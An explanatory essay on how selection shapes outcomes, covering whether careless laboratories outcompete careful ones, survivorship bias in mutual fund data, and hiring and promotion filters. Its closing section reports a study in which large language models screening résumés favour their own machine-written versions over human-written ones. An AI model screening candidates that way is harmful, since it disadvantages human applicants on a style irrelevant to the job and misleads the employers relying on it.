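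Individuals also differ in their research practices. Krishna and Peter (2018), in *It is advisor attitudes that are likely to shape students attitudes*, asked students who had recently completed a thesis about their use of questionable research practices, which make a significant result more likely. Almost half said they had used at least one. But selection can act only if such differences exist between laboratories that compete for the same jobs and grants, and neither study examined this.

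### Do publication counts decide careers?

Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research agency. Those hired in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22.

This shows fiercer competition, but not that the papers won anyone the job. Rejected applicants may have increased their output just as much, partly because more papers now have several authors. Smaldino and McElreath say there is substantial but anecdotal evidence that search committees rely on publication counts. They also cite a finding that most new tenure-track hires trained at a small number of elite universities, which typically have very high publication rates. That fits selection for output, but committees could also be choosing for prestige or talent.

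Even if committees reward output, this harms rigour only if less careful researchers publish more papers. A direct test would compare the rigour of laboratories with the number of papers they publish. Most of the evidence instead compares the reliability of individual papers with their citations, which also count toward promotion.

### Do unreliable papers get more citations?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three large projects that repeated experiments published in psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a finding as replicated if the new experiment gave a significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap did not change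 significantly after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure.

Reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Experts who bet beforehand on which papers would replicate predicted the outcomes well, so reviewers could probably have recognised many of the weaker papers.

A trade-off like this could produce the citation gap by itself. Suppose a journal accepts papers that score highly on interest and reliability combined. Among the accepted papers, the less reliable ones will tend to be more interesting, even if the two qualities are unrelated among all submitted papers. The gap would then reflect how the journal chooses papers, and unreliable work in general might have no advantage. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they did not observe rejected papers and that their results are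 not evidence of causation.

The blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) quotes Carol Ting's objection to the paper of the same title. She argues that one replication with a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the original finding was false, so it is a mistake to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable on that basis. The blogger agrees, and points out that the press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". A commenter asks whether replicators had picked famous papers that they expected to fail.

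Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 2021 paper already addresses part of this. Its three replication projects drew on all experimental papers from certain journals and periods, which limited the replicators' freedom to choose. They also tried a measure with no cut-off, the replication's effect size relative to the original's. Papers whose effects replicated at full size had 85 fewer citations than papers whose effects vanished, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). A more serious weakness, which they concede, is that the citation gap within the psychology project alone is small and not significant.

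Findings from other studies are also mixed on whether replicable work gets more or fewer citations. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a modelling paper, reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the opposite of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Among computer models of biological systems from 2013 to 2020, those that other researchers could reproduce had about 30% more citations.

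Estimates also differ on how much a failed replication reduces citations of the original paper. Von Hippel (2022) estimated a reduction of 5 to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, used 228 failed replications and estimated an average decline of 14%. Even on the higher estimate, a paper keeps most of its citations, so the penalty is far milder than in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

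### Do trainees inherit methods?

The most direct evidence that researchers inherit habits from their supervisors concerns a good one, data sharing. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* compared 211 pairs of supervisors and PhD candidates at four Dutch university medical centres, using 2,062 publications. According to the journal's published review, candidates had higher odds of sharing their data if their supervisors shared theirs. Krishna and Peter report that advisors' attitudes, at least as students perceive them, also matter for questionable practices.

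Part of this resemblance may have causes other than teaching. If a speciality expects researchers to share data, both supervisor and student will tend to do so, and a student who values openness may look for a like-minded supervisor. The Dutch study also looked at papers from PhD theses, where the supervisor may have decided whether to share. For selection to work as it does in the model, the student has to keep the habit after leaving and setting up a new laboratory.

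### Fifty years of low power

In 1962 Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies had far too little statistical power, so they were likely to miss real effects. To find out whether researchers had responded, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. They took 25 of the reviews from two earlier surveys and found the rest by searching papers that cited one of those surveys.

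On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, meaning a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups. That chance showed no sign of improving over time, and the year explained about 0.1% of the variation between reviews.

Power depends on the size of the effect, so the figure of 24% does not mean that researchers missed three quarters of all real effects. A comparison of two groups with about 79 people each has 24% power for a small effect, but it would detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations 88% of the time.

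*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)*, a large replication project, found a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies it retested, equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. In the replications, the median was 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A study with 79 people per group looks large enough to detect the first effect reliably but much too small to detect the second. Researchers who relied on published findings may therefore have believed that their studies were large enough.

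The flat trend in power is also hard to interpret. Power might have fallen if careless laboratories had been displacing careful ones, but it may already have been as low as journals would accept, or selection may have cancelled out the effect of repeated warnings. Without any selection, power would still have stayed flat if researchers had kept using the sample sizes they were taught. The reviews cover different fields at different times, so they could hide trends within a field. Smaldino and McElreath say that their data are far from a complete picture and may overestimate power because they include only published results.

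The reviews do not test the model's main prediction either, because it concerns effort, not power.

### Has research improved since the replication crisis?

From about 2012, reports of failed replications led psychologists to question much of their published research. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. He calculated what share of their significant p-values were weak, meaning between 0.01 and 0.05. That share fell from 32% before the crisis to about 26% in 2024, which is close to what studies with 80% power should produce.

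Sample sizes also grew. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 people to about 250. In other areas, such as cognitive and clinical psychology, samples are 50 to 100% larger than they were a decade ago.

These are indirect signs of reliability, since an article with strong p-values can still be wrong. The 2026 replication project tested reliability directly by trying to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the rate did not differ significantly by year of publication. But sample sizes in psychology only began to rise rapidly around 2015, so a set of papers that ends in 2018 would miss most of the improvement.

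Outside psychology there is less sign of progress. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that p-hacking in economics was declining.

### What could explain the improvement?

Selection among laboratories is probably too slow to explain most of the growth in sample sizes. If a laboratory lasts 30 years, about a third close in a decade. If the third with the smallest samples closed and every replacement used very large samples, the median sample would rise only to the old 83rd percentile. This assumes that surviving laboratories did not change and that all laboratories ran equally many studies. For the median to reach 250 in social psychology, one in six of the old laboratories would already have needed samples that large, and selection would have had to be almost perfect. More likely, many existing researchers changed what they did.

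Selection among papers can work much faster. If journals start rejecting small studies they once would have accepted, the average published sample grows even if every laboratory carries on as before. Bogdan's results suggest that journals became stricter. Leading journals used to publish weaker results, on average, than other journals, but they now favour stronger ones.

New rules may also have changed how researchers work. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) describe top journals that began requiring authors to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions, and how they chose their sample size. Some researchers may have changed voluntarily because they had learned how easily the old methods produced false positives. Others may have found an easier way to recruit people. Online platforms let a psychologist test 250 people with less effort than it once took to bring 90 into a laboratory,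 so a larger sample doesn't necessarily mean a more careful researcher.

Trends in the average article cannot separate the effect of the new rules from changes in the researchers themselves. One could separate them by following the same researchers as they publish in journals with and without the rules.

The rewards for rigour may also have changed, which would affect future selection. Among psychology articles from 2020 to 2024, those with few weak p-values had 22% more citations than those with mostly weak ones. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report weaker p-values than researchers elsewhere. Bogdan estimates that their choice of topics and methods explains about two thirds of this association. For example, top universities do more clinical and biological research, where large samples are expensive.

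### Cheating, incentives, misunderstanding or selection

The same weak methods could have persisted because researchers p-hacked on purpose, because their habits responded to rewards, or because they misunderstood statistics. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino accepts that some scientists commit fraud and some don't know how to use good methods. But he doubts that incompetence is the full explanation, and chooses to believe that most scientists want to learn about the world.

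Smaldino and McElreath's best argument against simple misunderstanding as the explanation is the direction of the errors. They observe that common misunderstandings of statistics all seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much less common. If scientists were merely confused, more of their mistakes should make their work harder to publish.

This suggests that something favours mistakes that help researchers, but it need not be selection among laboratories, in which careless laboratories leave more successors. Journals that prefer positive results will print more of the mistakes that produce them. Researchers may also check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one, and so catch more of the mistakes that hurt them.

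Evidence of p-hacking is also ambiguous about intent. An excess of p-values just below 0.05 looks the same whether researchers knew they were cheating or sincerely believed that the analysis that gave a significant result was the right one.

Even an apparently clear response to incentives could involve selection. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as frequent in biomedical abstracts. Smaldino and McElreath interpret this as a response to pressure to stand out. But if researchers who wrote that way won more grants and trained more students, the words could have spread without anyone changing their style.

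Smaldino and McElreath do not claim to have ruled out the alternatives. They write, "Reality is probably a mix of these explanations," and call the available evidence "really insufficient". Their working assumption is that most researchers are honest and trying their best.

### Following laboratories and their descendants

To separate selection from changes in behaviour, one would need to measure each laboratory's rigour at two dates, count how many of its trainees went on to run laboratories, and measure the rigour of those new laboratories. One could then use the Price equation to estimate how much of any decline in rigour came from selection. No published study appears to have done this. Bogdan tried to use part of his data to study researchers who moved between universities, but did not report the results.

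A study of research on the immune system of fruit flies comes closest to showing such selection. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility* (Lemaitre and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,006 claims published between 1959 and 2011. Other work had verified 61% of them and directly challenged 7%. It had challenged 6 of the 227 claims (2.6%) from the 13 group leaders who entered the field before 1995, and 63 of the 779 claims (8.1%) from the 143 who entered later.

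The rise in challenged claims therefore came with new group leaders, as one would expect if the field's make-up had changed. The rate for the earlier leaders is imprecise because it rests on six claims. More fundamentally, new leaders can arrive without any selection among the old ones. Leaders who had already been first authors in another laboratory in the field had lower rates of challenged claims, so some of the rise may have come from people who trained outside the field. In the Price equation, these people would be newcomers without ancestors. Selection could explain the rise only if the laboratories with more challenged claims had trained more of the later group leaders.

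## What does the survival of investment funds hide, and what does it select?

A mutual fund pools many people's money, and a manager invests it. Funds report their returns regularly, so researchers can follow them from launch to closure. Nobody appears to have done this for laboratories. Investors want a skilled manager (the target) but often choose by past returns (the proxy), which depend heavily on luck. Suppose the managers of 1,000 funds have no skill, so each fund has an even chance of beating the median fund in any year. About 31 of them (1,000 ÷ 2⁵) will beat it five years in a row.

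Poor returns have two consequences that people often confuse. When a fund closes because of poor returns, its history may vanish from the databases, which makes the remaining record look too good. When investors move their money to funds with better returns, the industry itself changes.

### What the databases leave out

Many commercial databases list only funds that still exist. Because funds usually close after doing badly, the average return in such a database is too high. This error is called survivorship bias.

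To measure survivorship bias, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked all funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, cites their estimates of the bias as 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points of alpha a year. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its exposure to broad market movements doesn't explain.

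The bias is larger in studies that cover more years. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, used data on 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Leaving out the funds that disappeared raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points in five-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one, so a fund that starts doing badly near the end of a sample is usually still open, and its bad returns stay in the data.

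A newer estimate from a fund company is similar. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* reports that 2,545 of 4,102 funds did not survive the period from 1991 to 2020, and that leaving them out overstates the median alpha by 0.60 points a year.

Survivorship can also hide the cost of high fees. Carhart and colleagues found that, across all their funds, each extra percentage point of annual expenses was associated with a return about 1.15 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from a one-for-one loss. Among funds that survived the next five years, the return was only 0.44 points lower. Expensive funds were more likely to disappear, so those that survived had probably been luckier.

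### Does survivorship make luck look like skill?

Persistent performance, where funds with good past returns also tend to do well later, could be a sign of skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed with numerical examples that survivorship could create this pattern among funds with no difference in skill.

Suppose every fund has an expected return of zero, but yearly returns have a standard deviation of 5% for steady funds and 15% for volatile ones. Any fund that loses more than 10% in a year closes. Among the funds that survive a given year, the steady ones return an average of 0.3% that year and the volatile ones 6.4%, because closures have removed the volatile funds' worst results. In a database of funds that survived two years, the volatile funds therefore look better in both years.

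But the bias can also make performance seem to reverse. If funds close only after two bad years, many of the survivors have one good year and one bad one.

Carhart and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger in real data. They ranked funds by their alpha over the previous three years. In the full data, the top tenth went on to earn 0.36 percentage points a month more than the bottom tenth. When they kept only funds that survived to 1995, the gap fell to 0.19 points. Survivor-only data therefore understated persistence, even though it overstated average returns.

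Other work also suggests that survivorship did not create the persistence. In the simulations in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, the false persistence was always smaller than the persistence found in recent empirical studies. *J Shape of Performance Persistence* examines the effect of survivorship when researchers sort funds into more than two groups. Volatile funds cluster at both ends of a ranking, so if survivorship alone were responsible, survivors with the worst past returns should later do better than those in the middle. Carhart and colleagues tested for this J-shaped pattern and did not find it.

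However, this persistence was little help in picking winners. After costs and an adjustment for market-wide factors, the top tenth of funds had an alpha of −0.01% a month, so they did not stay ahead. The bottom tenth stayed behind, with an alpha of −0.36% a month.

### Skilled funds that close after bad luck

Adding the dead funds back into the data creates a smaller error in the opposite direction, at least in measures of managers' skill. Linnainmaa (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, points out that a fund's poor results may be partly bad luck. If the fund closes, later results can't offset the bad luck, and its recorded alpha stays below its true alpha.

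A two-year example shows both errors. Each fund has a true alpha of zero and gains or loses 10% a year with equal probability. Funds that lose in the first year close.

| First year | Second year | Share of funds | Fund's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | closed | 50% | −10% |
| +10% | +10% | 25% | +10% |
| +10% | −10% | 25% | 0% |

The surviving funds average +5%, which is survivorship bias. The equal-weighted average across all funds is −2.5%, because the closed funds' single bad year counts as much as the survivors' two years. This is a reverse bias, since no fund has a negative alpha. As Linnainmaa notes, it affects estimates of managers' skill but not of the returns available to investors. An investor who held all the open funds each year would still expect to earn zero.

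About a third of the funds Linnainmaa studied, all of which started in 1984 or later, did not survive ten years. According to Larocco (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, funds that survived five years had an average alpha of 0.19%, compared with −4% for those that did not. Linnainmaa estimated how much of this was bad luck by modelling how investors learn about a fund from its returns. The published estimate of the reverse bias is 0.43 points a year, down from roughly 0.8 in the 2010 working paper. After the correction, most funds still have negative alphas, but about 12% have alphas above 2% a year, net of fees. Investors who abandon funds with poor records are therefore probably discarding some skilled managers.

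### What money that follows returns selects

Institutions choose fund managers through searches that often rank candidates by past returns, according to WEDGE Capital Management's *Survivorship Bias* (2025). These comparisons can leave out most of the candidates that once existed. In the data used by *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018), only 882 of 6,660 funds had a full ten-year record.

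Ranking by return also favours risk. If half of all funds are steady and half volatile, as in the earlier example, volatile funds will make up about 97% of both the top tenth and the bottom tenth in any year. They therefore gain money overall only if investors move money into winners faster than they pull it out of losers. Volatile funds also close more often. In the data of Carhart and colleagues, 4.5% of aggressive growth funds disappeared each year, compared with 2.9% of long-term growth funds.

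*U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, gives the latest American figures on what happens to top-ranked funds. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, produces indices that compete with active managers for investors' money. Of 1,010 funds in the top half in 2021, 7.92% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Among large-cap funds, which buy shares in big companies, 4.49% stayed in the top half.

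Some of the more striking results in such reports are also close to what would be expected by chance. None of the 505 American funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, but only about two would have done so by chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard* reports that one of 169 funds did so in Canada, where 0.7 would be expected by chance.

The funds' results are also not independent of one another. Of the large-cap funds in the top half in both 2021 and 2022, nearly nine in ten fell out of it in 2023. If their results had been independent luck, only half would have been expected to. Of the small-cap funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020, 58% were in the bottom quarter for the next five years. Many of these funds had probably made similar bets, such as favouring the same kind of company, which did well in one period and badly in the next.

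Shared bets could also explain the best evidence of persistence in the American report. About 49% of funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there in 2024 and 2025, almost twice the 25% that chance would give. Their managers may have been skilled, or one style of investing may have done well for three years. An investor who picks funds by a three-year record may therefore be picking a style just before it goes out of favour.

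### Could skill exist without persistence?

Berk and Green (2004) argued in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that fund managers can be skilled even if their good performance doesn't persist. Good managers attract money, and a larger fund makes it harder for them to beat the market because they run out of good ideas and their trades move prices. Money keeps flowing in until investors no longer expect the fund to beat the index after costs.

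Suppose investors believe that a manager can beat the index by 3% a year before costs. The fee is 1%, and trading costs take another 1% for every $100 million in the fund. At $100 million, investors still expect to beat the index by 1%, so they add money until the fund reaches $200 million and the expected gain over the index is zero. If a good year then raises their estimate of the manager's ability to 4%, the fund grows to $300 million. The manager's yearly fees rise from $2 million to $3 million, but investors again expect no gain over the index.

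In this example, past returns direct money to the better managers, and because investors use past returns well, those returns stop predicting future ones. In terms of the Price equation, with averages weighted by money, selection raises average ability, while growth makes each successful fund less able to use its manager's ability. We therefore can't tell from winners' failure to keep winning whether investors are selecting skill or luck.

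The argument fits the top of the ranking better than the bottom. If investors left bad funds as readily as they join good ones, the bad funds would shrink or close until they no longer lagged. But in the data to 1995, the bottom tenth continued to lag. Some investors may not have been paying attention, and high fees could have kept returns low whatever the manager's ability.

### Funds the public never sees

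Fund companies can also select among funds before the public can invest in them. In incubation, which Richard Evans studied in *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), a company gives several new funds seed money, lets them build track records in private, and then opens the ones with the best records to the public. Linnainmaa explains that when these funds could add their earlier returns to the databases, the data overstated the returns investors should expect.

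Suppose a company starts ten funds whose managers have no skill, and the funds' yearly returns have a standard deviation of 5% around the market's. After three years, the best of the ten will have beaten the market by an average of about 4.4% a year. The company can open that fund to the public and close the other nine.

This can happen without any manager gaming the measure. The managers could invest as they otherwise would, without knowing that the company will open only one fund. But the company is gaming the measure if it runs the ten funds to get an impressive record to advertise. If it is honestly trying out ten strategies and believes the best record shows the best one, it is making the same mistake as the investors. The published returns would be the same in both cases.

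Researchers can reduce the resulting bias by leaving out a fund's earliest returns. Linnainmaa left out a fund's returns until it held more than $5 million, reasoning that seed money is probably less than that.

Fund managers do sometimes game the comparison. Carhart and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Brown and Goetzmann in which some funds changed their stated objective in a way that improved their performance relative to their new peers. The change raised the previous year's relative return by an average of 9.8 points in that study, but by only 0.61 points in Carhart and colleagues' data, where the improvement was not statistically significant.

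### A filter with little inheritance

Fund closures and mergers select only weakly for past returns. In the American data, 23% of funds in the bottom quarter for 2016–2020 closed or merged in the next five years, against 10% of those in the top quarter. This reduced the bottom quarter's share of the remaining funds only from 25% to about 22%. If past returns were normally distributed, the selection intensity would be about 0.05, ignoring differences within each quarter. An animal breeder who keeps the top 20% achieves an intensity of 1.40 in a single generation.

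In some markets, returns hardly affect which funds close. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2011) found that whether a bond fund disappeared depended mainly on its size, flows of money and expenses. Flows probably select more strongly on returns than closures do, since investors can move money long before a fund closes.

Inheritance is weak too. When a firm launches a fund to imitate a successful one, it can copy the strategy but not the luck. Existing funds also change. Over the same five years, about a quarter of American stock funds changed style, according to the classification Ganti and colleagues used. By contrast, the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model keep their methods for life and pass them on almost unchanged.

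Fund selection therefore mostly filters on a very noisy score. If past returns are almost useless for judging skill, choosing by them does little better or worse than choosing at random, so investors are disappointed but the industry's average skill does not fall. Lasting harm would require the winners to have traits that are bad for investors and easy to copy. Risk-taking may be one such trait, since it helps funds reach the top of a ranking and new funds can easily imitate it. High fees are also easy to copy, but they reduce the returns investors see, so selection on those returns should favor funds with lower fees.

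## What do hiring and promotion filters do without any gaming?

Hiring, like choosing a fund, is mostly a filter with little inheritance, but it leaves more data missing. An investor can look up the later returns of a fund they turned down if it stayed open, while an employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. Even if every applicant is honest, this missing data can make a useful test look worthless and unrelated skills look negatively correlated.

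### One applicant pool

In an invented example, 400 people apply to a company for 300 jobs. A test shows who has technical skill, and an interview shows who is good with people. Half the applicants have each skill, and the two skills are unrelated. Technical skill adds 1 unit to a person's monthly output and skill with people adds 2. The company hires everyone who has at least one of the skills.

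| Technical skill | Good with people | Applicants | Output of each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 3 | Hired |
| Yes | No | 100 | 1 | Hired |
| No | Yes | 100 | 2 | Hired |
| No | No | 100 | 0 | Rejected |

Across the whole pool, applicants who passed the test would produce 2 units on average, and those who failed would produce 1. Among the people the company hired, both groups average 2 units, so the test looks worthless in the company's records. But if the company dropped the test, it would hire the 200 applicants who are good with people and fill the other 100 places at random, and average output would fall from 2 to 1.83.

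An employer that hires on a single score ends up with staff who all have similar scores, which is called range restriction. In this example, the staff still differ in their test results, but everyone who failed the test had to be good with people to be hired, which hides the test's value. Both effects can occur together.

The two skills, which were uncorrelated in the pool, also have a correlation of −0.5 among the staff. Only half of the staff with technical skill are good with people, compared with all of the staff without it. Statisticians call this Berkson's effect, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. It can arise when strength in one trait makes up for weakness in another, as with the journal that accepted papers on their combined interest and reliability. If the company had hired on the test alone, skill with people would have remained unrelated to the test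 score.

A manager who knows only the staff might conclude that technical people tend to be bad with people, and then count technical skill against future applicants. The performance of the 100 rejected applicants would correct both mistakes, but the company never observes it.

### How well do selection tests work?

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. A correlation calculated from employees may be too low, so psychologists often adjust it upward. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that many of these adjustments were much too large.

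The best-known estimate for cognitive ability tests comes from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies on a test battery run by the US Employment Service. The average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Correcting for inconsistency in the ratings raised it to 0.36, and also correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

The adjustment for range restriction assumed that employees' scores varied only 67% as much as applicants' scores. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and in the rest they did not give employers the scores. The employers had therefore hired by other methods, such as interviews. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with test scores.

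Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.5 between different selection methods. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, an employer who hires the top 30% by interview gets employees whose test scores still vary 90% as much as applicants' scores do. For that figure to fall to 67%, the correlation would have to be about 0.8 or higher and the employer extremely selective.

Other analyses measured range restriction in a few studies and applied the average to the rest. One analysis of European research had an estimate for only 20 of its 120 studies, and 78% of the studies had tested existing employees. Replacing or dropping such adjustments, and adding newer research, gave these validities:

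| Selection method | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The figure for work samples fell because a newer analysis replaced an old review, and the one for integrity tests fell because a second analysis found much weaker results. Range restriction is the main reason the figure for cognitive ability tests fell. If scores and performance are normally distributed, an employer who hires the top 10% by cognitive ability should now expect them to perform about 0.54 standard deviations above the average applicant, rather than 0.90.

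*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the argument and described situations in which range restriction would be substantial. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such situations are uncommon, and that the group supports adjusting for range restriction when the necessary information exists. Their 2022 paper had also tested a deliberately extreme case, in which every employer hired the top 5% of applicants using a method that correlated 0.5 with the one under study. Assuming this raised their estimates by only 0.02 on average.

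Hunter's figure of 67% is harder to dismiss because he calculated it from actual test scores, which varied 67% as much within each job as across all the jobs combined. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences doubted the comparison, since people who apply for the same job are more alike than the whole workforce. But Sackett and Ostgaard found that applicants' scores vary only about 10% less than the workforce's. Allowing for this would raise the 67% to about 74% and lower Hunter's validity from 0.51 to about 0.47. A later set of 264 studies of the same test battery, however, gave a figure of 94%, and it is unclear why the two sets differ so much.

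A direct comparison of employees with applicants supports the smaller adjustment. Fine (2025) used samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people from two large financial institutions, and the applicants' scores were not subject to the usual range restriction. The correlation between scores and performance did not differ significantly between employees and applicants. If hiring had greatly narrowed the range of scores among employees, their correlation should have been lower. But the study covered only one assessment tool, so it cannot establish that the smaller adjustment is right for cognitive tests.

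### Why people disappoint after promotion

In their satirical book *The Peter Principle* (1969), Peter and Hull claimed that employees tend to rise to their level of incompetence. In a paper also titled *The Peter Principle*, Lazear (2003) argues that regression to the mean would lower performance after promotion even if firms always promoted the right people, because those who earn promotion have usually had good luck.

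A firm can allow for this by raising the standard for promotion. In one of Lazear's examples, workers are more productive in the senior job than in the junior one only if their ability is at least 2 standard deviations above average. Luck varies as much as ability, so on average half of an exceptional performance is luck. The firm should therefore promote only workers whose performance is at least 4 above average, measured in standard deviations of ability. Someone who just meets this standard will average only 2 above the next year, but promoting them was still the right decision. If the standard deviation of luck is only a tenth as large as that of ability, the standard for promotion falls to 2.02. (Lazear gives 4.01 and 2.08, which are slightly too high.)

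The same reasoning applies when the senior job needs different skills. Part of a good salesperson's success may come from a talent for selling that is no use in management. Salespeople who get promoted tend to have more of this talent than average, but no more talent for management than anyone else. Those who stay in a job for years are on average worse at it than the people who first entered it, because the better ones have moved up. With enough levels, most people end up in a job they have no special talent for.

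Workers may also try harder before a promotion decision and relax afterwards. One can distinguish this from luck by looking at the candidates who were not promoted. If luck explains the fall in performance after promotion, these candidates should improve, because they had worse luck than average before the decision. If effort explains it, their performance should fall too, because they no longer have a promotion to work for. Lazear suggests that academics who are denied tenure should do better on average at their next university. But they will also have different colleagues and perhaps less motivation, so the comparison is difficult in practice.

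### Salespeople as managers

In Lazear's model, performance falls even though firms promote the right people. But *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) finds that firms often pass over people who would make better managers. The study covered 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. They measured a manager's quality by how much the manager improved subordinates' sales, after accounting for differences between subordinates and for conditions at the firm each month.

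Naked Capitalism's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), a summary by the researchers, reports that a worker with twice a colleague's sales is roughly 15% more likely to be promoted in any given month. Among workers who became managers, however, one with twice another's pre-promotion sales contributes 7.5% less to subordinates' sales.

Berkson's effect could produce this negative relationship among managers even if selling and managing ability were unrelated across the whole workforce. A weak seller needs some other strength to get promoted, such as obvious talent for managing, while a top seller does not. The relationship therefore doesn't show that good sellers generally make bad managers.

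It doesn't show that the firms chose badly, either. A firm that cared only about managerial quality might promote weak sellers only when they were outstanding in other ways, which could raise the average managerial quality of the weak sellers it promoted. Comparing people who only just got promoted is more informative. If a firm applies the same standard to everyone, these people should make equally good managers whatever their sales.

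To study workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people at the time, Benson and colleagues used monthly changes in each firm's promotion rate, excluding the worker and the worker's team. Among these workers, those with higher sales became worse managers, so the firms had been applying a lower standard to top sellers. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting the people most likely to manage well would have raised average managerial quality by 30%.

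The firms may have knowingly accepted worse managers. Promoting workers on sales gives them a reason to sell more, and may also seem fairer than promoting them on a manager's judgement. Firms gave sales less weight in promotions when managers led large teams, where a bad manager does more damage, and when strong performance pay already rewarded selling. This supports the incentive explanation, but it doesn't show that the extra effort was worth the loss in managerial quality.

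Firms could also have used a better predictor. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but this experience was not consistently related to promotion. Benson and colleagues suggest that firms may avoid rewarding it because workers could trade credit to add fake collaborators. Sales are harder to game, so a firm may promote based on sales even though doing so selects worse managers.

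### Learning about the people an employer rejects

When promoted managers do badly, a firm sees only one kind of mistake in its promotion rule, which is promoting the wrong people. Lazear notes that people who miss the standard are undervalued on average, just as those who meet it are overvalued. A firm that responds only to the failures it sees may keep raising the standard without noticing how many good people it turns away.

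An automated screen trained on past hires has the same gap in its data. In a hypothetical case, an employer hires 100 people a year from familiar universities, and 60% of them succeed. It has never hired self-taught applicants and thinks their success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 80%, for an average of 55%. A screen that always chooses the applicants with the highest expected success rate will never select them, so the employer will never learn which rate is right.

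Hiring 20 self-taught applicants in the first year would give the employer one fewer successful hire on average. If their success rate is 80%, the employer will almost certainly learn this from the trial. Hiring only self-taught people for the next nine years would then produce 180 more successful hires. There is an even chance that the rate is 80%, so the expected gain is 90 successful hires, compared with an expected loss of one in the first year.

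To take advantage of this, a screen can add a bonus to the scores of applicants whose prospects are uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman test a screen that deliberately samples such applicants. This kind of screen is hard to test on old records, because they don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

The bonus is worthwhile only if the employer will hire again and can use what it learns. The employer also has to record results independently of the original score, because a supervisor who knows that someone was an experimental hire may judge them differently.

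### Language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen résumés, and applicants use them to write résumés. This can lead the screening to favor a particular writing style that is irrelevant to the job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common, had several models write their own versions, and then had the models evaluate the results.

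Most of the models favoured their own versions of the résumés over the human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the paper's measure, the bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. DeepSeek-V3 also strongly favoured its own versions over LLaMA 3.3-70B's, but GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own over other models'.

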